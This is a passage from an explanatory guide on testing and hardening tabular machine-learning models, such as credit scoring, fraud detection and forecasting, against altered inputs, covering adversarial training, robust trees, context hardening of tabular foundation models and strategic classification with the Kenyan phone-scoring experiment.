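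The tester can also keep the model fixed and enlarge the permitted changes step by step, repeating the count each time. This shows how large an attack the company can tolerate and whether the risk jumps at a particular size.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data, apart from the permitted changes. It also requires training to be a convex optimisation problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover boosted trees or most neural networks, so the tester has to count their failures on separate test data.

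Forecasts from past values have a domain constraint of their own. A model that forecasts sales from the last 30 days uses Monday's figure in 30 successive forecasts. An attack that treats each forecast separately might raise Monday's figure for one and lower it for the next, but the company's records contain only one Monday. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much this matters. They allowed changes of up to 10% in each past value and reported the percentage increase in the average squared error:

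increase = (error under attack − error without attack) / error without attack × 100%

On road traffic data, a one-step gradient attack that ignored the rule increased the error of the neural network TimesNet by 86%. Imposing the rule afterwards, by picking one of the conflicting changes at random for each past value, cut the increase to 3.8%. An attack with the rule built in raised the error by 15.5%. As with the loans, enforcing the rule only at the end made the attacker look much weaker than they were, but here ignoring the rule also greatly exaggerated the danger.

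The average error over the whole test can hide a serious attack. If an attacker doubles the error in 5% of hours, and those hours are otherwise typical, the average error rises by only 5%. *INTARG* (2026), a study of attacks on power forecasts, therefore measures the error only when the attacker changed something.

Even then, forecast error may be a poor measure of harm. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked electricity price forecasts that factories use to move production to cheap hours. With changes small enough to be hard for a person to notice, the factories kept about 90% of the financial advantage of flexible production over running at a constant rate. The direction of the errors mattered more than their size. If a factory has a fixed amount to produce, raising every hour's forecast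 by €20 creates a large error but doesn't change which hours look cheapest. An attack that makes expensive hours look cheap is more harmful because it raises the factory's costs by shifting production into those hours.

A company that already monitors its data can limit the attacker in its tests to changes that its own alarm would miss. Anand and Pappas (2026) set the limit this way in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, with a detection threshold that the company chooses to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate. They argue that the risk of detection constrains real attackers more than any fixed limit on the size of a change. A more sensitive alarm allows the attacker fewer changes but raises more false alarms.

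### What a test report should state

The person who decides whether to deploy or harden a model often hasn't run the test. They need enough detail to judge whether a good result reflects a robust model or an easy test:

- the model's version and cut-off, and the number of test cases with each outcome
- whether the test cases are more recent than the training data, as they will be in use
- who the attacker is, what they know and which columns they can change
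- the domain constraints, and whether the attack obeyed them during its search or the tester only filtered the results
- the budget, in money or in the columns' own units, with results for several budgets
- the attacks used, the number of steps or queries, and the result of trying them on a model with a known weakness
- how many cases the tester attacked, how many decisions changed in the attacker's favour, and how many of those came from valid records
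- the share of frauds or defaults caught at the cut-off, before and after the attack
- PR-AUC before and after the attack, next to the scores of random ranking and the worst possible ranking
- the number of runs and the variation between them
- any cases left undecided because the search ran out of time
- for forecasts, the error at the attacked times and the money lost through the decisions that followed

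The main result should fit in a sentence that a manager can use. For the invented lender, it might read: "We attacked 400 refused applications, and 60 of them could have gained approval with valid changes costing the applicant less than £50."

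## Training models that withstand altered inputs

Once a test attack has found altered records that fool a model, the company can train the model on those records, labelled with their true outcomes. This is called adversarial training. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested only defences of this kind, because attackers who know about other defences have got past them. Adversarial training protects some models well but ruins others, and it can make a lender refuse more honest applicants.

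### A minimum over models of a maximum over attacks

Ordinary training searches for the parameters, the numbers inside the model, that make its average error on past cases as small as possible. Adversarial training searches for parameters that keep the error small even after the most damaging change to each case:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(h(x + δ; θ), y) ]

- x holds the features of a past case, and y is its true outcome.
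- Δ(x) is the set of changes an attacker could make to that case, given the mutability mask, the domain constraints and the budget.
- h(x + δ; θ) is the prediction for the altered case by a model with parameters θ.
- ℓ measures the error.

The maximum is a test attack and the minimum is training. No program can solve the whole problem exactly for a large neural network, so in practice it alternates between the two:

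1. Take a batch of past cases.
2. Attack the current model with some or all of them, for example with ten steps of PGD.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the altered cases, usually mixed with unaltered ones.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

The program has to keep generating new attacks because the input changes that fool the model may be different after a few training updates. Training with ten attack steps on every case takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

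A lender should apply simulated attacks only to past cases that ended in default, since it wants to reject borrowers like these. Each altered case keeps its outcome, because someone who defaulted would still have defaulted if the form had falsely shown £5,000 more income. A real pay rise would have lowered the risk, but the model receives the same number in both cases, so it learns to count a high income less in every applicant's favour.

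### What protection costs the invented lender

The lender's formula is simple enough to find the maximum by hand. Suppose applicants can overstate their income by up to £5,000 and raise their average balance by up to £500. The worst change uses both limits in full, so the log-odds of default fall by at most

0.40 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.325

The refused applicant's score starts at −1.15 and can fall to −1.475, an apparent 18.6% chance of default. That is below the 20% cut-off (a score of −1.386), so the lender approves the loan.

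The lender can prevent this without retraining by assuming that every applicant has made the largest possible change. It then approves only people whose log-odds are below −1.386 − 0.325 = −1.711, which lowers the cut-off from 20% to about 15.3%. Nobody whose true risk is above 20% can then get a loan by altering their inputs within those limits.

With this protection, the lender refuses honest applicants with a default risk between 15.3% and 20%, whom it would have approved before. One of them might earn £40,000, keep an average balance of £1,000 and have missed one payment, which gives a 17.5% chance of default. More than four in five such borrowers would repay. The stricter cut-off also gives honest applicants an incentive to lie, because this applicant could still get the loan by overstating income by about £4,000.

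The protection also depends on how realistic the assumed limits are. The original applicant now has to overstate income by about £14,000 instead of £5,900, but that is no harder if the lender doesn't verify income, so checking payslips would protect the lender more than this training does.

Adversarial training can change the weights as well as the cut-off. If it halved the weight on income, the largest possible fall would drop from 0.325 to 0.225, and the guarded cut-off could rise to 16.6%. But income helps predict default, so the new formula would be worse at identifying which honest applicants will default. Lowering the weight to zero is equivalent to removing the feature, the simple defence that Kireev and colleagues used for comparison.

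### Results on real loans

TabularBench covers more than 200 neural networks trained in different ways on five datasets, one of them Lending Club loans. It predates current tabular foundation models and includes no hardened tree models. Simonetto and colleagues measure robust accuracy as the share of bad loans that a network still identifies after CAA, the two-stage attack described earlier, alters the inputs.

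The table shows percentages before and after adversarial training. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and recall that the benchmark reports.

| Network | Bad loans caught, no attack | Bad loans caught under attack | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 38 → 45 |
| RLN | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 37 → 39 |
| VIME | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 36 → 35 |
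| STG | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 36 → 6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 35 → 0 |

TabTransformer ended up catching the most bad loans under attack, but it also refused another 7 in every 100 good borrowers. RLN started lower, improved slightly more, and refused only about 2 more in every 100. A lender that looked only at robust accuracy would choose TabTransformer, and might lose more money from the extra refusals than it saved on bad loans.

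Although STG seems to have become much easier to fool, its main problem is that it approved nearly everyone, and so stopped catching bad loans even without an attack. Its overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 78.8% because about 80% of borrowers repay. Its AUC fell only from 0.709 to 0.679, so it still ranked borrowers almost as well as before, and most of the damage came from where its scores lay relative to the cut-off. A lender could have moved the cut-off to catch more bad loans, but the benchmark doesn't show how well the model would then have resisted attacks.

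Conversely, a model can have perfect robust accuracy and still perform poorly. One version of TabNet rejected every applicant, so its robust accuracy was 100% but its overall accuracy was 20%.

A fair comparison needs models that refuse similar numbers of people. The benchmark allows such a comparison because it also includes STG trained on synthetic loans. These were generated with CTGAN, a neural network that learns to produce artificial records resembling real ones.

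| Training of STG | Bad loans caught, no attack | Bad loans caught under attack | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4% | 53.6% | 64.6% |
| Adversarial | 15.6% | 12.1% | 78.8% |
| Ordinary, with synthetic loans | 83.3% | 59.5% | 50.3% |
| Adversarial, with synthetic loans | 82.0% | 81.2% | 50.5% |

Without an attack, the last two models have almost the same accuracy and catch almost the same share of bad loans, so the gain under attack, from 59.5% to 81.2%, comes from adversarial training. Both models refuse many people, including about 58% of good borrowers, because of the synthetic loans. Few lenders could use either model without changing the cut-off.

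Adding synthetic data to adversarial training on the loan data raised VIME's robust accuracy from 10.4% to 76.8% but lowered RLN's from 63.0% to 54.3%. The simplest method, which makes a new record by combining half the columns from each of two real records with the same outcome, did best in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. Simonetto and colleagues found no method that was best in every case, so a company has to try several on its own data.

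### Training for one attack and facing another

A model may learn to resist only the attack it trained on. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested their network with the same method, so their defence results may not hold against other attacks. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, from September 2026, tests for this problem by pairing each of several training attacks with each of several test attacks.

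The study used almost 400,000 Lending Club loans and three types of model: a logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer. Its attacks could change only what an applicant might plausibly influence, such as income, debts, the purpose of the loan and the postcode:

- The fast gradient sign method is the one-step attack that Fok and colleagues used, here aimed at making defaulters look safer.
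- PGD covers the same distance in up to 40 smaller steps.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision.
- Salt-and-pepper noise pushes some values to their extremes at random, without trying to help the applicant.

In each adversarial version, a fifth of the training examples were attacked. The mixed version combined all four attacks. The table shows the percentage of defaults that the transformer caught.

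| Training | No attack | One-step attack | DeepFool | Random noise | Lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 73.9 | 50.5 |
| One-step attack | 68.4 | 94.4 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 64.6 |
| PGD | 73.9 | 94.3 | 72.9 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| DeepFool | 72.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Random noise | 72.5 | 62.5 | 46.7 | 70.3 | 46.7 |
| Mixed | 75.0 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 |

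Protection was strongest when the training and test attacks matched. The one-step attack and PGD were nearly interchangeable, but training on either did not help against random noise.

The scores above 94% overstate how well the models resist manipulation. After training on the one-step attack, the transformer caught 94.4% of defaulters who altered their data but only 68.4% of those who told the truth, so a real applicant would be more likely to escape detection by being honest. The paper explains that both gradient attacks change the features by a fixed amount, and the trained model learns to recognise that shift as a sign of default. An applicant who changed the features by half as much might escape detection, but the study doesn't test the trained models against smaller changes.

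DeepFool changes each record only as much as necessary, so it leaves no such mark. According to the paper, the smaller gains from training on these altered records are genuine.

Applicants can choose how to manipulate their answers, or answer honestly, so the lowest figure in each row is the most useful. By that measure, mixed training was best for the transformer. It raised the worst result from 50.5% to 72.8%, while the share of good borrowers refused stayed at about 16%. The logistic regression improved similarly. For the ordinary neural network, the worst result stayed at about 70%, but the share of good borrowers refused fell from 17.5% to 13.8%.

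These small losses in accuracy may not carry over to other lenders. The study's models had an AUC of about 0.90, while the TabularBench models reached only about 0.72 on loans from the same company. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many published versions of the Lending Club data contain columns that give away the outcome. If the study's version does, its models could rely less on the features that applicants control and still predict well. The study repeated its tests on loans from another company, Prosper, and found the same pattern of protection, although its models were much less accurate there.

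### Passing an attack through to calculated features

Attacks used for training, like those used for testing, should alter the raw fields. Otherwise the model learns from combinations of features that no series of payments could create.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, describe a method developed at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. Their attack changes only the raw fields of a fraudulent payment, then updates the calculated features to match. Some of these updates are exact. For example, if the last hour's payments on a card total 1,200, including the current payment of 100, reducing that payment to 50 reduces the total to 1,150.

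Changing the time of a payment is harder, because a different set of earlier payments then falls within the last hour or day. Recalculating every feature inside the training loop would take too long, so Melo and colleagues estimate them in two ways:

- For groups with many payments, such as all purchases from a large online shop in a month, they look up the average value of the feature at the new time. One payment more or less makes little difference.
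- For small groups, such as the payments on one card, they train separate models that predict how each feature changes when the payment moves.

They dropped the features that these models predicted badly, which did not significantly reduce the fraud model's performance.

The budget limits the total points an attacker's changes can add up to, and Melo and colleagues based the point values on interviews with fraud experts. Disguising the network takes 3 points and disguising the location takes 4. Changing the time takes up to 18, and changing the amount takes up to 26. Using a new card number takes 33, and switching to a completely different card takes 49. They call the values illustrative, but the order is plausible, since a thief can hide a location more easily than obtain another stolen card.

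The fraud model consists of boosted trees, which have no useful gradient, so the attack tries many values for every raw field, keeps the single change that lowers the fraud score most, and repeats. After each round of attacks, the program adds the altered frauds to the training data and grows more trees to correct the new errors. It stops when the model no longer improves on attacked validation data. Attacking 5% of the frauds in the training data worked about as well as attacking more, and reduced accuracy on unaltered payments less.

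The experiments used about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Melo and colleagues measured how well each model detected fraud while falsely flagging at most 1% of legitimate payments. By this measure, the ordinary model lost about 30% of its performance under moderate attacks and was no better than guessing under the most aggressive ones. The hardened models avoided most of that damage but performed 4% to 7% worse on unaltered data.

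Training against larger attacks did not always give better protection. A model trained against attacks of up to 30 points, too few for a new card, resisted small attacks better than models trained against larger ones. A card issuer should therefore train against attacks of the size it expects, rather than the largest its computing power allows.

The attack alters one payment at a time, so it doesn't cover a thief who first makes several purchases to raise the card's average.

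### Trees that choose their splits by the worst case

Robust decision trees resist attacks without training on attacked examples. The algorithm that builds an ordinary tree chooses each split by how well it separates the outcomes in the training data. Robust training instead scores each split by how well it would separate the outcomes if every case close enough to the threshold could cross it in the most damaging way.

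Suppose a lender has 100 past borrowers, half of whom defaulted, and is choosing between two splits:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Stated income below £30,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Stated income of £30,000 or more | 10 | 40 |
| At least one missed payment | 35 | 15 |
| No missed payments | 15 | 35 |

The split on income misjudges 20 borrowers and the split on missed payments misjudges 30, so an ordinary tree chooses income. Now suppose that 25 of the 40 defaulters with low incomes are within £5,000 of the threshold and can overstate their income enough to cross it. The higher-income group would then contain 35 defaulters, and the split would misjudge 45 borrowers. Applicants can't change their missed payments, so a robust tree chooses that split instead. It might also keep income but move the threshold to a figure with fewer defaulters just below it. (Real programs usually score splits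 by how mixed the groups are, which leads to the same choice here.)

This calculation has to be fast, because a program may consider thousands of thresholds for each split. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) describes the two main methods. Chen and colleagues developed an algorithm for the worst case of a split, along with a faster approximation that adds only a fixed amount of work per threshold. The later GROOT method finds the exact worst case with the same small amount of extra work. Both methods apply to single trees and random forests. Exact methods would take too long for boosted trees, so Chen and colleagues adapted their approximation to XGBoost.

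Even an exact method protects only one split at a time. An attacker needs to change the final score, which depends on many splits together, so a tester still has to attack or certify the whole model.

Gerlach and colleagues compared robust tree methods on six datasets, including German credit data and online card payments, with at most 10,000 rows each. They chose the size of the attacks so that about 10% would succeed against an ordinary random forest. GROOT's forests and those of Chen and colleagues gave clearly the best accuracy relative to training time, both with and without attacks. Another method, Treant, often failed to finish within 48 hours on the larger datasets.

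The models that trained quickly and performed well typically took a long time to certify. A company that wants proof of robustness should therefore time both training and certification at small scale before choosing a method. Certification also takes much longer as trees get deeper and more numerous. On the larger datasets, smaller changes fooled ordinary forests when their trees were deeper. Limiting depth may thus be a simple way to make a forest both more robust and easier to check, provided that accuracy doesn't suffer.

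The attacks in this comparison could change any column by the same amount, and the researchers turned categories into ordered numbers. The results therefore show which methods are efficient, but not how well they would protect a lender against applicants who can change only a few columns.

Companies that prefer to add attacked examples to their training data need an attack that works on their type of model. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested an XGBoost model that detects phishing addresses, averaging its accuracy over attacks of increasing size. Average accuracy was 0.36 under Square Attack but 0.98, the same as without an attack, under ZOO, which estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time. ZOO's changes were usually too small to cross a split in the model's trees, so the model's score stayed the same and ZOO couldn't estimate a useful gradient.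 Training on examples from such an attack wouldn't make the model more resistant, but a test with the same attack would suggest that it had.

Rajhans and Khawarev also hardened a small neural network by making a fifth of its training examples one-step attacks. This raised the same average by 0.08 to 0.12 (it started at 0.61 for phishing addresses) and lowered accuracy on unaltered data by 2% to 4%. They did not harden the trees.

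### Hardening a foundation model through its examples

A company can harden a tabular foundation model by adjusting its parameters, as in ordinary adversarial training. It can also leave the parameters alone and change the model's context, which is the set of past cases shown to it. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* compares the two approaches on TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Both models are older than TabPFN-3, which led Baesens and colleagues' comparison on credit data.

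Neither TabPFNv2 nor TabICL was robust to begin with. Without an attack, each caught about 60% of the bad loans in the Lending Club test data. Under attack by CAA, TabPFNv2 caught 9.0% and TabICL 10.2%.

Those figures assume that the attacker has the exact context. In a separate test, attackers prepared their records on TabPFNv2 without it. They reduced detection to about 33% on average with a different sample of loans from the same data, and to 46% with only a tenth of the context. The results varied widely between runs, but a lender has good reason to keep its context private.

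To harden the context, the program divides it into five parts. It attacks one part while the model uses the other four as context, then puts the altered cases back with their true outcomes. It does the same with the other parts and repeats the whole process up to 20 times. Each attack starts from the original cases, because otherwise the changes would add up and exceed the budget. The model's parameters stay the same throughout.

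The table shows the percentage of bad loans or phishing addresses caught under CAA.

| Hardening | TabPFNv2, loans | TabICL, loans | TabPFNv2, phishing | TabICL, phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| Parameters adjusted, using CAA | 12.0 | 20.4 | 31.2 | 22.6 |
| Context altered, using CAPGD | 14.7 | 20.8 | 25.9 | 31.0 |
| Context altered, using CAA | 41.2 | 39.6 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

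Altering the context with CAA worked far better than adjusting the parameters, and it lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy on unaltered loans only slightly, from 68.1% to 67.5%. The paper suggests that these models rely more on their context than on their parameters on new tasks.

The choice of attack mattered just as much. Hardening TabPFNv2 with CAPGD, the gradient half of CAA, gave it little protection against the full attack. The best results came from using the same attack for training and testing, although the test budget was larger (0.5, compared with 0.3 in training). The peer-to-peer lending results are a reason to test the hardened context with a different attack too.

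The paper contrasts these results with a robust accuracy of 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG on the loans. With adversarial training alone, however, STG reached only 12.1% in TabularBench and 13.4% in the paper's own later table. The 81.5% very probably describes STG trained on both attacked examples and synthetic loans, because it almost matches TabularBench's 81.2% for that model and first appeared in an earlier version of the paper, in a table that used the best defence for each network. That model misclassified about half of the unaltered loans.

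RLN is a better comparison for a lender. With adversarial training alone, it caught 63.0% of bad loans under attack, compared with 41.2% for the hardened TabPFNv2. But it refused about 39% of good borrowers, while TabPFNv2 refused roughly 31%. Some of RLN's advantage may therefore come from a stricter cut-off, so a lender should set both models to refuse the same share of good borrowers before choosing between them.

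## Building scores for people who adapt to them

Adversarial training prepares a model for attackers who can change a record up to a fixed limit. Ordinary applicants instead change their data as far as the reward justifies, so a company that changes the weights in its scoring formula also changes how people behave. Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules that account for this response.

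The theory treats scoring as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The company moves first by choosing a rule, which it publishes or which leaks. People then change their data if the gain exceeds the cost. If the company knows those costs, it can predict the response to each possible rule and choose the one that will work best after people have responded. According to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), Brückner and Scheffer showed in 2011 how to solve this game by building people's responses into the error that training minimises. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, but they also found a fast method for some kinds of cost.

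### How far people move

Suppose a person's reward equals their score, as it might with a credit limit that rises with every point. The score is a constant α plus a weight βₖ times each feature xₖ. Let x̄ₖ be the feature's natural value, the one it would have if nobody were scoring it. Changing the feature costs ½cₖ(xₖ − x̄ₖ)², so each further unit of change costs more than the last. For each feature, the person maximises

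βₖxₖ − ½cₖ(xₖ − x̄ₖ)²

The best choice is the point where one more unit costs as much as it earns, βₖ = cₖ(xₖ − x̄ₖ). Rearranging gives

xₖ = x̄ₖ + βₖ/cₖ

A person moves each feature by its weight divided by its cost. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a cost of 1, the person moves it by 2, which adds 4 to the score and costs the person 2. If the cost is 10, the person moves it by only 0.2, which adds 0.4.

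People respond differently to a yes-or-no decision. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) derives their response when costs rise in proportion to the change. Applicants change nothing if they already qualify or if reaching the cut-off would cost more than approval is worth. The rest move just far enough to reach the cut-off, using the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost.

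### Why differences between people do the damage

If everyone finds a given feature equally hard to change, everyone's score rises by the same amount, the sum of βₖ²/cₖ over the features. The ranking stays the same, and the company only has to subtract that amount from the model's constant. With a yes-or-no decision, it can raise the cut-off by the most that anyone could profitably gain and still approve exactly the people it would have approved if nobody had adapted. People still waste effort changing their data, but the predictions are no worse.

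The ranking can change when costs differ. For example, an applicant with a natural value of 5 and a cost of 10 should rank above one with a natural value of 4.5 and a cost of 1.

| Weight | First applicant's score | Second applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 + 0.4 = 10.4 | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| 1 | 5 + 0.1 = 5.1 | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 + 0.025 = 2.525 | 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 |

Halving the weight halves the natural gap between the two applicants but quarters what each gains by manipulation, so a small enough weight restores the right order. A company that expects manipulation should therefore usually put less weight on features that some people can change much more easily than others. But if the people who can easily change a feature are also the ones the company wants, the change is informative, and the feature may deserve more weight.

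### Measuring the costs in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested this theory with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyan lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones, and the researchers built an app that worked similarly. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls, texts and apps used. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them.

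The first stage measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment so that the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Because the amounts were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments.

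The table shows some of the estimated costs, along with the weekly change that the response formula predicts for a payment of one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |

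Participants clearly responded to the payments overall, but the estimates for individual behaviours are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, paying one cent per text increased the number of texts by 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1.

The highest estimates may also be misleading. Participants hardly changed the average length of their calls, and the method pushes uncertain estimates upwards, so it rated call length as almost impossible to manipulate. But when the researchers later asked outsiders to guess how people would respond to such payments, one pointed out that two friends could leave a line open all day. A behaviour that few people changed in a week may be easy to change once somebody thinks of a trick.

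Manipulation was also easier for some people than for others. Participants who reported advanced technical skills found it 9% easier on average, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### A rule that expects a response

The second stage used these costs to build scoring rules. Ordinary training would choose the weights that best predict the outcome *y* from natural behaviour. The robust method instead minimises the average of

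[y − α − Σ βₖ(x̄ₖ + βₖ/cₖ)]²

The weights appear twice because they determine both how much each behaviour counts and how far people will change it. The company doesn't know how easily a particular person can manipulate their behaviour, so the program averages the error over many random draws from the estimated range of abilities. Björkegren and colleagues ignored how paying for one behaviour affects another, which their data could not measure precisely. They also limited each rule to three features so that participants could understand it.

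One challenge promised up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the participant had a high income. These are the two rules for that challenge, in cents:

standard: 301 − 0.395 × texts sent + 0.065 × texts received + 0.625 × calls made

robust: 305 − 0.107 × texts sent − 0.121 × evening texts + 0.542 × calls made

The robust rule puts much less weight on texts sent and drops texts received, but it keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to change.

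Other challenges rewarded participants for appearing to have traits such as being intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The researchers randomly assigned participants a standard or robust rule, and randomly chose whether the app showed them the formula. Participants who saw the formula also got an earnings calculator. Those who didn't see it often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. In the income challenge, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes were not statistically significant.

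The table shows the root mean squared error across all challenges. This error measures how far payments were from what participants should have received given their true characteristics.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23%. If a company disclosed its rule and also switched to a robust one, its error would be 9.3% higher than with a secret standard rule and 11% higher than with a secret robust rule. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018, revised in 2023), put the first two increases at 17% and 6%.

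With disclosure, the robust rules had an 11% smaller error than the standard ones, a statistically significant difference. For the income challenge alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance.

The average probably overstates the usual benefit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) chose challenges partly because the standard and robust rules differed, according to their online appendix, and this favours outcomes that are sensitive to manipulation. One check in the appendix also casts doubt on whether disclosing the standard rules increases their error. Among people whom the researchers had not already paid to change the same behaviours, the standard rules had a larger error when secret ($5.12) than when disclosed ($4.68), although the first figure is imprecise. The disclosed robust rules still had a smaller error, at $4.11.

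### From small payments to loans

The average payment was close to the size of a typical Kenyan phone loan at the time, about $4.80. But participants kept their payments, whereas borrowers have to repay their loans, so the incentives are not equal.

The reward for manipulation was sometimes tiny. The response formula predicts that a typical participant facing the standard income rule would send about 11 fewer texts, make one more call, and earn about 5 cents more, on an average payment of $3.34. A loan of several thousand dollars would justify methods that aren't worth the trouble for 5 cents. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in one day. The cost estimates are of little use for predicting what someone like that would do.

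The phone data also explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so even without manipulation, these rules were barely better than paying everyone the same amount. A lender with a more accurate model has more to lose from manipulation.

Competition makes a robust rule harder to maintain. Once a company lowers the weight on a feature, people manipulate it less and it becomes more informative than its weight suggests, so the company is tempted to raise the weight again. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, distinguish organisations that can commit to a rule, such as a search engine or a government, from competitive markets such as lending. A lender that ignored useful information could lose its best customers to a rival that used it.

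The experiment therefore shows that ordinary people respond to a disclosed rule and that a company can measure and allow for their response. It doesn't show how large the effect will be for a lender. A lender could estimate how hard it is for its own applicants to change their behavior, but most apply only once, so it could not observe the same person under several rules. Björkegren and colleagues repeated their estimates using one randomly chosen week of payments per person. The average over many such draws almost exactly matched the original estimates, though an estimate from a single draw would be less reliable.

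Asking people to predict responses is cheaper than measuring them. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers in the US, how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations, rules based on these guesses predicted income much better than the standard rule did, and intelligence slightly worse.

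### Dropping features, keeping secrets and retraining

The simplest alternative is to drop the features that people can easily change. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, this made the rules harder to manipulate but sometimes less accurate overall, and in extreme cases it left no useful features. The robust method did better because it could still use some of the information in behaviours that people can change. However, features can sometimes be dropped with almost no loss of accuracy, as in Kireev and colleagues' Twitter data.

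Secrecy worked fairly well in Kenya, where participants who didn't know the formula could not manipulate it effectively. But they had only a week to respond to each challenge, and the researchers designed the study to limit what participants could learn from one another. A lender's customers have years to compare experiences, and copying attacks can reveal a model without any leak. Secrecy also conflicts with demands that companies explain their decisions. The robust rules showed no measurable loss in performance while secret, so a company that never intends to publish its rule can still use a robust one in case people work it out.

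Many companies combine secrecy with frequent retraining. This can fail because each new model is trained on people's responses to the previous one. If people inflate a feature, it predicts the outcome less well, so the next model gives it little weight. People then stop inflating it, it becomes informative again, and the following model restores its weight. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this cycle with three features, one of them a strong predictor that some people could change very easily. The table shows the average squared error.

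| Rule | On its own training data | After people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

A company that looked only at the training data would think the standard rule was nearly perfect. The researchers chose the numbers to show how bad the problem can get. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, about four rounds of retraining came close to the robust rule, but further rounds made the predictions worse again. Predictions of intelligence eventually became worse than if the company had never retrained.

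The robust method requires predicting how people will respond, which is harder for boosted trees than for a linear formula. A tree's score jumps at each split, so people close to a split have a strong incentive to manipulate. The 2023 version of the paper adapts the method to a single decision tree by scoring each possible split according to where people would end up after responding to it. The adapted trees resemble the robust trees that Gerlach and colleagues compared, except that people cross a split only when the reward exceeds their cost. Björkegren and colleagues tested the adapted trees only on small constructed examples.

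### When people leave a field blank

People can also manipulate a score by withholding information. Suppose a lender lets applicants choose whether to link their bank account, and fills in the average balance for those who don't. If balances are evenly spread between £0 and £4,000, the average is £2,000, and everyone with less than that gains by not linking.

The lender will eventually notice that applicants who withhold their balances have only £1,000 on average and start using that figure for missing balances. Applicants with between £1,000 and £2,000 then gain by linking their accounts, so the average among the rest falls to £500. This continues until the lender treats a missing balance as zero and nobody gains by withholding.

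That is unfair to applicants who have no account they can link. Suppose they make up a fifth of all applicants, and their savings are as large as everyone else's. They keep the value of a blank from falling to zero. If the lender keeps updating that value, it drops from £2,000 to £1,333, then to £1,238, and settles at about £1,236. Applicants with less than that decline to link an account, and the lender can't tell them apart from those who have none to link. Someone with £2,000 and no account to link is treated as having £764 less, which adds 0.19 to the log-odds of default in the lender's formula. The lender could reduce this harm by accepting other evidence, such as paper statements, and by recording whether an applicant declined to provide a value or was unable to.

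The Kenyan experiment cannot show how common such withholding is, because the analysis included only weeks in which participants accepted the challenge and uploaded their data.

### Telling gaming from real improvement

Some responses to a score are good for the company. An applicant who pays off debts to get a loan may become a safer borrower, while one who borrows from a relative to inflate a bank balance does not. The usual theory of strategic classification treats both as gaming, because it assumes that responding to a score doesn't change people's true outcomes.

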